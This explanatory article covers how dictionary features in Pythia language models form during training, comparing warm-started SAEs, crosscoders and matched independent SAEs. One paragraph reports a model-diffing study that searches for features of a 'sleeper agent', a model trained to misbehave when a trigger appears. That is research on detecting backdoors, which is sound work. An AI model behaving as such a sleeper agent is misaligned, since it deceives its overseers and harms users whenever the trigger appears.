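# Gradual Drift and Abrupt Formation of Dictionary Features During Training

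## What a dictionary feature is and what can change about it during training

A dictionary feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that responds to something recognisable in the input, such as text in Arabic script or the word "century". Researchers have extracted thousands of these features, mostly from fully trained language models. Fewer studies track how features form during training. A feature might appear within a short stretch of training, perhaps as the model's error drops, or it might form slowly and keep changing until late in training.

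The language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. A model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start out random. At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, the loss measures how poor the predictions were, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and the evidence on how features form comes almost entirely from comparing checkpoints.

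### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A transformer carries a vector called the residual stream for each token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each component of the network as reading this vector, computing something from it and adding the result back. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, or readout, turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. An activation is the value of an internal vector at one place in the network for one token. It may have 768 coordinates in a small model and several thousand in a larger one.

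A single coordinate of a network's activations seldom has one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

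Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen by training a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because an active feature also produces a weak signal along its neighbours' directions. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so they interfere less. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions. Large models also have far more room than the toy network. A space of *n* dimensions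 holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder computes how active each feature *i* is on an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

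Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constants that training sets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of decoder directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The number of features $F$ usually exceeds the number of dimensions several times over. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

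$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$. Many SAEs prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length 1, so the factor drops out. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this in its study of features across checkpoints. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) favours a different design, which keeps the *k* largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no activity penalty.

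A dictionary feature thus consists of a direction $d_i$ and a rule, made of $w_i$ and $b_i$, for when that direction is in use. Researchers fit the dictionary separately from the language model, which never uses it. A difference in a feature from one checkpoint to the next can therefore come from the model or from the fit.

### Four properties that can change separately

Bricken and colleagues examined one feature, for Arabic script, in unusual detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share ranges from 25% when the feature is weakly active to 98% when it is strongly active. When they subtracted the feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This was an independent check on what the feature does, because the SAE has access only to the model's activations,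 not its predictions.

That example contains four things to measure at each checkpoint. The first is strength, which is how much the feature adds to the activation when it is active, or $f_i(x)\lVert d_i \rVert$. In an SAE with decoder vectors of length 1, strength equals the feature's activation $f_i(x)$. In a crosscoder, a dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once, strength is reflected in the decoder norm $\lVert d_i \rVert$, which can differ between checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) use this norm to measure feature growth in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*.

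Then there is the decoder direction itself, whatever its length. The firing pattern is the set of tokens on which the feature is active, and how strongly; for most readers this is what gives the feature its meaning. Last comes the effect on the output. For a feature in the final hidden state, leaving aside the normalisation that transformers apply there, the contribution to the logit of token *v* is

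$$f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot r_v$$

where $r_v$ is the row of the readout for that token. A feature in an earlier layer also acts through every layer in between.

These four can change at different times during training. In the last formula, for example, $r_v$ can change while everything about the feature stays the same. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", applying the model's readout at training step 1,000 to the hidden state from that step gives the wrong verb, "is", a higher score than "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score.

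A feature's direction can also change while its firing pattern stays the same. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that, for word embeddings, one can apply an invertible transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Suppose training slowly rotates all the activations at some layer while the later weights rotate to match. If an SAE rotates along with them, every feature will fire on the same tokens as before, but every direction will have moved. Real training may not be this tidy, but Xu and colleagues, working on layer 4 of Pythia-410M-deduped, found directions that kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled. Conversely, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) warns that two features can write in similar directions without being active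 on the same tokens or affecting one another.

The encoder can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a feature has $b_i = -2$, and on its top-activating tokens $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$ grows by 0.5 per checkpoint, from 0.5 to 3. The activations $f_i$ at the six checkpoints are then 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the feature is inactive for four checkpoints and then switches on, even though the underlying quantity rose at a constant rate. A feature can therefore change gradually in one of the four properties and abruptly in another, so each has to be assessed separately.

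### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The standard measure of drift is the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder directions at two checkpoints,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on length, so a feature can double in strength while the cosine stays at exactly 1.

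Interpreting a cosine such as 0.3 requires knowing what cosines unrelated directions typically have. For two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the second vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the first vector. By symmetry, this coordinate has mean 0, and its square has an average of 1/*d* because the squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. An appendix to *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same result. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions, 0.031 for 1,024 and 0.016 for 4,096.

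In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations above the average for two random directions, even though the corresponding angle, about 73 degrees, would look close to unrelated in two or three dimensions. The baseline is higher when one searches for the best match instead of comparing a fixed pair. Among roughly 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given vector will typically have a cosine of about 0.16. These figures assume that all orientations are equally likely. If the directions in a dictionary lean towards a shared axis, unrelated features will have higher cosines.

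### The Pythia checkpoints

Most measurements of feature formation use Pythia, a suite of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for studying training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One version of each size was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other, with "deduped" in its name, on a copy without near-duplicates. The residual stream has 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M, 1,024 in Pythia-410M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B.

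Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (the random starting weights), at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so steps correspond to amounts of text as follows.

| Step | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
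| 1,430 | 3.0 billion | 1% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

The table includes step 1,430 because the learning-rate warmup ends there. The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. It rises to its maximum during warmup, then falls to a tenth of that by the end of training. Other things being equal, steps early in the warmup therefore move the weights less, and a feature that changes around step 1,000 does so while the learning rate is still rising.

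A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. A phase change is a short stretch in which some measured property of the network changes much faster than before or after. The best-known phase change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports that the formation of these heads coincides with a visible bump in the training loss.

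### How the time axis shapes the verdict

Whether a change is "much faster than before or after" depends on how one measures time. Suppose a feature goes from 10% to 90% of its full strength between steps 1,000 and 10,000, on a plot that runs from step 1 to step 143,000. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, this tenfold span takes up about a fifth of the width, and the curve climbs smoothly. On a linear axis, the same steps take up 6% of the width, and the curve looks like a jump followed by a long flat line.

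Late in training, a logarithmic axis compresses changes instead of stretching them. A feature that makes the same climb between steps 100,000 and 109,000 again takes up 6% of a linear axis but less than 1% of a logarithmic one, where the climb looks nearly vertical. A feature that grows at a constant rate throughout training passes 10% at step 14,300 and 90% at step 128,700. Because 128,700 is nine times 14,300, this climb has nearly the same width on the logarithmic plot as the first feature's, although it took 80% of training and the first feature's took 6%.

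The number of steps measures data and computation, which favors a linear axis. But so much happens in the first 1% of training that a linear plot compresses those changes at the left edge. Xu and colleagues plot their measure of feature formation on a logarithmic axis and conclude from the smooth curves that most features form gradually. A rise can look gradual on that axis even if it takes up only a few per cent of the run. Reporting the steps at which a feature passes 10% and 90% avoids the ambiguity, because readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

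Checkpoint spacing sets a harder limit, because checkpoints can't show how quickly a change happened if it took less time than the gap between them. Between steps 512 and 2,000, Pythia has a single checkpoint, at step 1,000. A feature that is absent at step 512 and fully present at step 1,000 may have taken all 488 steps to form, or only five. Studies often widen the gaps by using only some of the checkpoints to save computation. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from after it. Their last eight run from step 47,000 to step 143,000 and are on average about 13,700 steps, or 29 billion tokens, apart. In that range, a feature that forms within a hundred steps and one that takes ten thousand can both be absent at one checkpoint and present at the next. A plot that connects the two checkpoints with a line will show the same gradual rise for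 both features.

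## How a feature is followed from one checkpoint to the next

An SAE's features come in no particular order. If we swap features 12 and 4,000, moving their encoder vectors, biases and decoder vectors together, the reconstruction and the loss stay the same. So when researchers train one SAE on the checkpoint from step 1,000 and another on the checkpoint from step 2,000, each from its own random start, feature 12 of one has no particular relation to feature 12 of the other. Reordering the features can't fully fix this, because dictionaries that start from different random weights learn partly different features even on the same data. This is why He and colleagues consider matching separate dictionaries error-prone and avoid it.

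Following a feature requires a rule for when two dictionary entries count as the same one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two such rules for layers, and the contrast applies equally to checkpoints. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues fits a single dictionary to all layers, so a feature is the same wherever it has the same direction. Under this rule a feature can't drift, because after a large enough rotation it counts as a different feature. Lindsey and colleagues instead call a feature the same if it is active on the same data, which allows it to rotate freely but not to change its meaning.

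### Warm-started SAEs

SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats features with the same index in successive SAEs as the same feature. They train the first SAE from a random start on checkpoint 0, the untrained model. For each later checkpoint, they start from the previous SAE's weights and train briefly on the new checkpoint's activations. Feature 12 in each SAE therefore develops from feature 12 in the SAE before it, and one can look up its direction and top-activating tokens at every checkpoint. The activations come from one layer of the model, run on text from its own training data.

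In the example on Pythia-410M-deduped, the first SAE trains on 300 million tokens. The next four, for steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, train on 5 million each, and all later ones train on 15 million each. The series covers every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that. With fewer than 60 checkpoints in all, training uses about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every SAE on 300 million tokens would have used about 17 billion.

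Xu and colleagues justify the short budgets with a theorem on how far activations can move in one training step. Let $x^{(t)}$ be a layer's activation on some token after step *t*. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights below that layer never has a length above *G*. Suppose also that the activation is Lipschitz continuous in those weights with constant *L*, which means that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

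$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

For any tolerance $\epsilon$, a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps the change in each step below $\epsilon$.

This bound covers a single step, but for most of training the SAEs are 1,000 or 5,000 steps apart. Over *n* steps the bound becomes $n\eta LG$, and we can't tell whether that is small for *n* = 5,000 without values for *L* and *G*. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. And a small change in the activations doesn't guarantee a small change in the dictionary that best fits them. Xu and colleagues present the theorem as motivation and acknowledge that real training may deviate from it.

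The method relies on SAE training to adjust each feature rather than reassign it when training starts from a nearly correct dictionary. The published comparison supports this only indirectly. The last SAE in the series has similar loss, explained variance and number of active features to an SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, but two dictionaries can match on these averages and still contain different features.

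Xu and colleagues list several ways tracking can fail. Activations that were distinct early on may merge, the gaps between checkpoints may be too wide, and an SAE learns only some of the possible features. Tracking broke down in a small Stanford GPT-2, one of the models they tested, when nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training. A feature index can also start out on one word and end up on another. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a study tool and don't claim that it enforces strict identity.

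In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use warm starts to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, looking for features of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They changed the model and the dictionary's training text in separate stages and picked out 169 features that rotated strongly (cosine below 0.7) in response to both changes. The language model Claude, which screened the features, flagged 12% of them as related to the misbehaviour, against 4% of a random sample. But when an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent as a control, Claude still flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features, against 3% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the change of text alone. A warm-started feature can therefore rotate because its dictionary is trained on different text. SAE-Track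 avoids this problem by using the same corpus at every checkpoint.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder needs no matching, because it is a single dictionary for all checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues designed it to span the layers of a model, and Ge and colleagues put checkpoints in place of layers. They ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and recorded the activations after layer 6. They did the same for layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation on token *x* at checkpoint $\theta$, the encoder adds up contributions from all checkpoints,

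$$z(x) = \sum_{\theta} W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

and a separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's activation:

$$\hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}$$

In the original design, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z(x))$, and training minimises

$$\sum_{\theta} \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta} \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

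Each feature has one activation per token (the shared code) and 32 decoder vectors, one for each checkpoint. This gives every feature a direction and a decoder norm at every checkpoint.

The norm of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint shows whether the feature is present there. Suppose a feature fires on Arabic script, but the model at step 128 doesn't yet represent Arabic script. Any vector that the decoder for step 128 adds on those tokens makes the reconstruction worse and increases the penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The penalty is a plain sum of norms, which suits this purpose better than the square root of the summed squares, an alternative that Lindsey and colleagues considered. The square root is almost flat in any norm that is small compared with the others, so it would put little pressure on small leftover vectors at checkpoints where the feature is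 absent.

Ge and colleagues changed two parts of this design, because ReLU with the simple penalty tends to produce many weak activations that are mostly noise. They replaced the ReLU with a gate that includes the decoder norm:

$$f_i^\theta(x) = z_i(x)\; H\big(z_i(x)\, \lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i} \rVert - t_i\big)$$

*H* is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise, and $t_i$ is the learned threshold for feature $i$. The same code can be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another because it is multiplied by the decoder norm before being compared with $t_i$. For example, if $z_i(x) = 2$ and $t_i = 0.1$, a decoder norm of 0.02 at step 512 gives a product of 0.04 and the feature is off, but a norm of 0.5 at step 2,000 gives a product of 1 and the feature is on.

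Their sparsity penalty uses the average of $\tanh(f_i(x)\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}\rVert)$ over a batch of tokens, written $\omega_i^\theta$:

$$\lambda \sum_{\theta} \sum_i \omega_i^\theta \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i^\theta}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Since tanh levels off at 1, $\omega_i^\theta$ roughly measures how often the feature is active, and the penalty is hardly larger for strong activity than for moderate activity. The bracket adds a further penalty for features that are active very often, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets how often a feature must be active before this extra penalty becomes significant.

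Because of the gate, absent features keep a small positive norm, so when Ge and colleagues measure how long features last, they count only checkpoints where the norm exceeds 0.3. An early form of a feature is also hard to distinguish from no feature at all if its norm is too small to pass the gate's threshold on any token. The norm is relative, because they first scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length. At the start of training in a GPT-2 model, position signals made up most of the activation, so the scaling made other features look weaker.

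Ge and colleagues checked that the decoder norm measures a feature's presence by training linear probes for the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M. For each feature and checkpoint, a logistic classifier used only that checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active on a token. If the model at a checkpoint already separates the relevant tokens, probe error should be low and the decoder norm should be large. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm across checkpoints averaged −0.867 over features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

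The probes don't use the decoder, so this is good evidence that the norm distinguishes presence from absence. It is weaker evidence about how a feature grows. If a feature's norm is near zero at half of the checkpoints and near its maximum at the other half, the correlation will be strong even if the norm is misleading at the two or three checkpoints in between. Accurate norms at those checkpoints are needed to tell whether the feature formed gradually or abruptly.

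The approach depends on a feature having the same firing pattern at every checkpoint where it exists. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages bad alignments. If two unrelated features shared an index, each would add noise whenever the other was active. Splitting one feature across several indices would waste dictionary space, though they find some cases of it. These arguments concern features whose firing patterns are identical or unrelated, and apply less directly to a pattern that changes gradually.

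The encoder sums contributions from all checkpoints, so a feature's code may come mostly from late ones, where the feature is strong. The decoder vector for an early checkpoint is then the one that best helps predict that checkpoint's activation from the late code. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the mature feature already existed, but it could miss an early precursor with a different firing pattern.

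A crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints it includes, which limits how many it can cover. Halving the number seems to do little harm. When Ge and colleagues refitted a crosscoder on every other checkpoint, 16 in all, the decoder norms changed over training in nearly the same way, but at lower time resolution.

### A crosscoder for readout weights

He and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's weights. Their parameter-trajectory crosscoding takes the rows of the readout, one for each token in the vocabulary, as its data. At each checkpoint *t* they subtract the mean row and divide by the overall scale. The normalised row $x_v^{(t)}$ of token *v* then goes through an encoder $E^{(t)}$, a gate and a decoder $D^{(t)}$:

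$$z_v = \sum_t \big(x_v^{(t)} E^{(t)} + b_E^{(t)}\big)$$

$$a_{v,f}^{(t)} = z_{v,f}\; \mathbf{1}\big\{ z_{v,f}\, \lVert D_f^{(t)} \rVert > \theta_f \big\}, \qquad \hat x_v^{(t)} = a_v^{(t)} D^{(t)} + b_D^{(t)}$$

The gate is the same as Ge and colleagues' but in different notation, with $\theta_f$ as the threshold. The method requires only the saved weights, without any text, and covers the whole vocabulary.

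A feature here is a group of vocabulary entries whose readout rows share a component, so it fires on words and word pieces rather than on positions in a text. If the final hidden state has a component along the feature's direction, the logits of all tokens in the group shift together, in proportion to the feature's decoder norm and to each token's code. The norm thus measures the feature's effect on the output, unlike the decoder norm in an activation crosscoder. As in an SAE, though, smaller codes can offset longer decoder vectors, so only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful. He et al. therefore divide each curve by its maximum.

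The dictionaries for Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and for OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different family, explain between 81% and 92% of the variance in the readout rows. He and colleagues also tested whether they could reconstruct eight Pythia checkpoints left out of the fit by averaging the encoders and decoders of neighbouring checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, this worked almost as well as reconstructing the fitted checkpoints. All eight are from step 10,000 or later, so the test doesn't cover early training.

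Another of their controls gives reason for caution about crosscoders generally, because the features the dictionary found depended on which checkpoints it was fitted to. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24.1% of features are strong early and then decay. When they fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. Leaving out the early part of the curves can't explain the drop, because the share in the main dictionary is still 25.4% when its curves also start at step 256. Ge and colleagues' fit on 16 checkpoints doesn't address this problem, since it used fewer checkpoints but kept the full range.

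Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings. A feature that appears at only some checkpoints may have the same problem, so it is worth reading its top-activating tokens before treating its norm curve as the history of a single concept.

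### Matching independent SAEs by firing pattern

The remaining approach is to train a fresh SAE at every checkpoint and look for pairs afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, do this for four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They record each feature's activation on the same 20,000 token positions. For a feature *u* at one checkpoint and a feature *v* at the next, similarity is the correlation of these two lists of activations,

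$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_u(s) - \bar a_u\big)\big(a_v(s) - \bar a_v\big)}{\lVert a_u - \bar a_u \rVert\; \lVert a_v - \bar a_v \rVert}$$

where *s* runs over the positions and $\bar a$ is a feature's average activation. Directions play no part in it, so they are free to move.

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The result can differ from matching the most correlated pairs first. Suppose *A* correlates at 0.9 with *P* and 0.8 with *Q*, while *B* correlates at 0.8 with *P* and 0.1 with *Q*. Matching the best pair first joins *A* with *P* and leaves *B* with *Q*, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs *A* with *Q* and *B* with *P*, for a total of 1.6.

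Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. They label matched features "stable", unmatched features at the later checkpoint "born" and unmatched features at the earlier one "died". A feature's lineage is a chain of stable matches.

For features that are either on or off and rarely active, a correlation threshold of 0.5 allows a feature to lose more of its tokens through narrowing than through replacement. If the earlier and later features are equally frequent, *r* is approximately the share of tokens they have in common, so a feature that replaces half of its tokens is at the threshold. If the later feature keeps some of the earlier one's tokens and adds none, *r* is approximately the square root of the share it keeps, so a feature can lose three quarters of its tokens before *r* reaches 0.5.

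Births and deaths also depend on the threshold for counting a feature as live. Stecher and colleagues require activity on at least 0.5% of the sampled positions, or 100 of the 20,000. The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model from *Towards Monosemanticity* was active on well under 0.5% of tokens, so it would not have counted as live. In layers 2, 5 and 8 of Pythia-160M, only 568 to 1,074 of the 49,152 dictionary features meet the threshold at any checkpoint. The method therefore follows broadly active features, and a feature can appear to be born when its activity rises from 0.4% to 0.6% of positions.

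The SAEs were trained on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), less than a thousandth of what Xu and colleagues used for their first SAE. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starts and with a larger training budget. The number of features with long lineages varied by at most 12% between random starts. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the matching finds the same features each time.

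### Three features at two checkpoints

This example shows how much the choice of rule can change the result. A hypothetical model has a three-dimensional activation space. At the earlier checkpoint, feature *A* fires on numbers, *B* on colour words and *C* on months, and their directions are the three coordinate axes. By the later checkpoint, training has rotated the whole space by 90 degrees around the diagonal (1, 1, 1), and the weights in later layers have adjusted to match. A fresh SAE finds *P* firing on numbers, *Q* on colour words and *R* on months. The table gives the cosine similarities between the old and new directions.

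| | *P* (numbers) | *Q* (colours) | *R* (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (numbers) | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.91 |
| *B* (colours) | 0.91 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| *C* (months) | −0.24 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

If we match features by firing pattern, the pairs are *A–P*, *B–Q* and *C–R*, each with a correlation of 1. On this matching, all three features kept their meaning, and each direction turned by about 71 degrees. If we match them by direction, the pairs are *A–R*, *B–P* and *C–Q*, each with a cosine of 0.91. On this matching, each direction turned by only 24 degrees, but all three features changed their meaning. A crosscoder would give the same pairs as the firing patterns, because three shared codes, each with two decoder vectors, reconstruct both checkpoints exactly.

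For a warm-started SAE, the result depends on the gap between checkpoints. In this example, each encoder vector equals its decoder direction, with a bias of −0.5. If the second SAE starts directly from the first, *B* responds to numbers with 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and doesn't respond to colours, since 0.33 − 0.5 is negative. Training will probably leave it on numbers. With a checkpoint every 10 degrees, *B* has a cosine of 0.99 with the new colour direction and at most 0.11 with the others, so it stays on colours and follows the rotation. The outcome changes at a rotation of 60 degrees between checkpoints, where *B* responds equally to colours and numbers.

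Real dictionaries have far more dimensions, so a rotated feature will seldom match another feature's old direction. It is more likely to resemble nothing in the old dictionary, and matching by direction would then record a death and a birth. Matching by firing pattern can also fail. If a feature keeps its direction while training replaces most of the tokens it responds to, its correlation falls below 0.5, and the procedure of Stecher and colleagues would again record a death and a birth.

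### How each method biases the result

Warm starts favour continuity. Every index exists from step 0, so a concept that forms at step 5,000 has to take over an index that previously represented something else or nothing. Xu and colleagues worried that early features might use up the dictionary, and tested for this by also running the series backwards. The short training budgets could add a lag. If 15 million tokens are too few for the SAE to complete a large rotation, the measured direction will trail behind the model's, and an abrupt turn will look smoother and later than it was.

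A crosscoder's shared code keeps each feature's firing pattern almost fixed by design. The gate can switch a feature off on its weaker tokens at a checkpoint, but it can't add tokens or change their order of strength. A gradual change of meaning therefore tends to show up as one feature fading while another grows, and it would be circular to cite crosscoder features as evidence that meanings stay constant. A feature's decoder direction can vary much more freely between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues start each feature with identical decoder vectors at all 32 checkpoints, so the differences they find between checkpoints arose during the fit.

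Independent SAEs have the opposite bias to warm starts and inflate both births and deaths. If the model has a feature at both checkpoints but only one of the two SAEs learns it, the matching records a birth or death that didn't happen in the model. These errors accumulate along a lineage. If the procedure recovers and matches a stable feature 80% of the time at each transition, and the errors are independent, only 33% of such features will have an unbroken lineage over the five transitions from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Stecher and colleagues' long lineages are therefore stronger evidence of persistence than their short ones are of turnover. In SAE-Track, the warm start favors persistence, so an index that changes its meaning is stronger evidence of turnover than one that keeps its meaning is of persistence.

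## How fast features form

Researchers need a measure of how much of a feature exists at each training step to tell whether it forms gradually or abruptly. Five groups have applied such measures to language models, four of them to Pythia. Their measures differ, and their conclusions range from smooth growth to sudden thresholds.

### Similarity among a feature's strongest examples

The progress measure of Xu and colleagues starts from the end of training. For each feature, they take the 25 tokens, with their contexts, that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They run these examples through every earlier checkpoint and measure how similar the resulting activations are to each other. For a set $A$ of activations, the mean similarity is

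$$\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A) = \frac{2}{|A|\,(|A|-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(x_j, x_k)$$

which is the average cosine over all pairs (300 pairs for 25 examples). The progress measure of feature *i* at step *t* subtracts the same average for randomly chosen examples:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_{\text{random}}^t)$$

If a feature had three examples instead of 25, the three cosines might be 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 early in training, for an average of 0.30. If random examples averaged 0.20, the measure would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the cosines later rose to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and the random average fell to 0.15, the measure would be 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

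Most of the curves in layer 4 of Pythia-410M-deduped are smooth, and Xu and colleagues conclude that features form mainly gradually. Token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", score high from step 0. Concept-level features respond to a group of related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication, and their curves start low, climb and level off.

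Token-level features can score high at step 0 without any learning. The residual stream starts as a vector that depends only on the token, so two occurrences of "century" have similar activations even in a network with random weights. Features for word endings start with intermediate scores because only some pairs of their examples have the same ending. If 10 of a feature's 25 examples are "-ing" and 15 are "-ed", half of the 300 pairs have matching endings and are similar from the start.

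A smooth average can hide jumps in the individual examples. Suppose two examples have a cosine of 0.1 until the model treats both as instances of the concept, and 0.9 after that. If one of 25 examples switches at each checkpoint, the average cosine over all pairs rises smoothly, reaching 0.28 after 12 have switched, 0.51 after 18 and 0.90 after all 25. If all 25 switched between the same two checkpoints, the average would jump too, so the smooth curves are evidence against the examples switching together.

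These trends are weaker evidence about any single feature, because the measure compares whole activations. If a feature makes up a share *p* of the squared length of two activations that otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine is *p*. A feature with a share of 5% could therefore appear in a single step and raise the measure by only 0.05. A larger rise has to come from several shared components, and their sum can grow smoothly even if each one appears abruptly. Xu and colleagues found the same trends when they compared SAE feature activations instead of the model's own, but that comparison has the same weakness because it also uses the full set of active features.

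The random baseline can also produce jumps. No cosine exceeds 1, so $M_i(t)$ can't exceed 1 minus the random similarity. When nearly all activations in the small Stanford GPT-2 briefly pointed the same way, the random similarity approached 1, and the measure dropped to almost zero and then recovered. Xu and colleagues found no such glitch in Pythia. Their curves look similar in the 160M and 1.4B models, in four deeper layers of the 410M model, and when the series of SAEs runs backwards from the final checkpoint. Warm starts are also unlikely to cause the smoothness because the main version of the measure uses an SAE only to choose the 25 examples.

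### Initialization features and emergent features

A crosscoder's decoder norms isolate single features better. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that most features follow one of two patterns. Initialization features exist in the random network, drop and recover suddenly around step 128, and then slowly decay. Emergent features begin to grow around step 1,000 and peak at widely varying later steps. In layers 0 and 1 of Pythia-160M, most features exist from initialization, which agrees with the high starting scores of token-level features in SAE-Track.

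The cause of the dip is unclear. The neighbouring checkpoints are steps 64 and 256, so the norms of many features fall and recover abruptly, within about 200 steps. The features themselves may not have changed, however. Because the norms are relative, temporary growth in some other component would make them all dip together.

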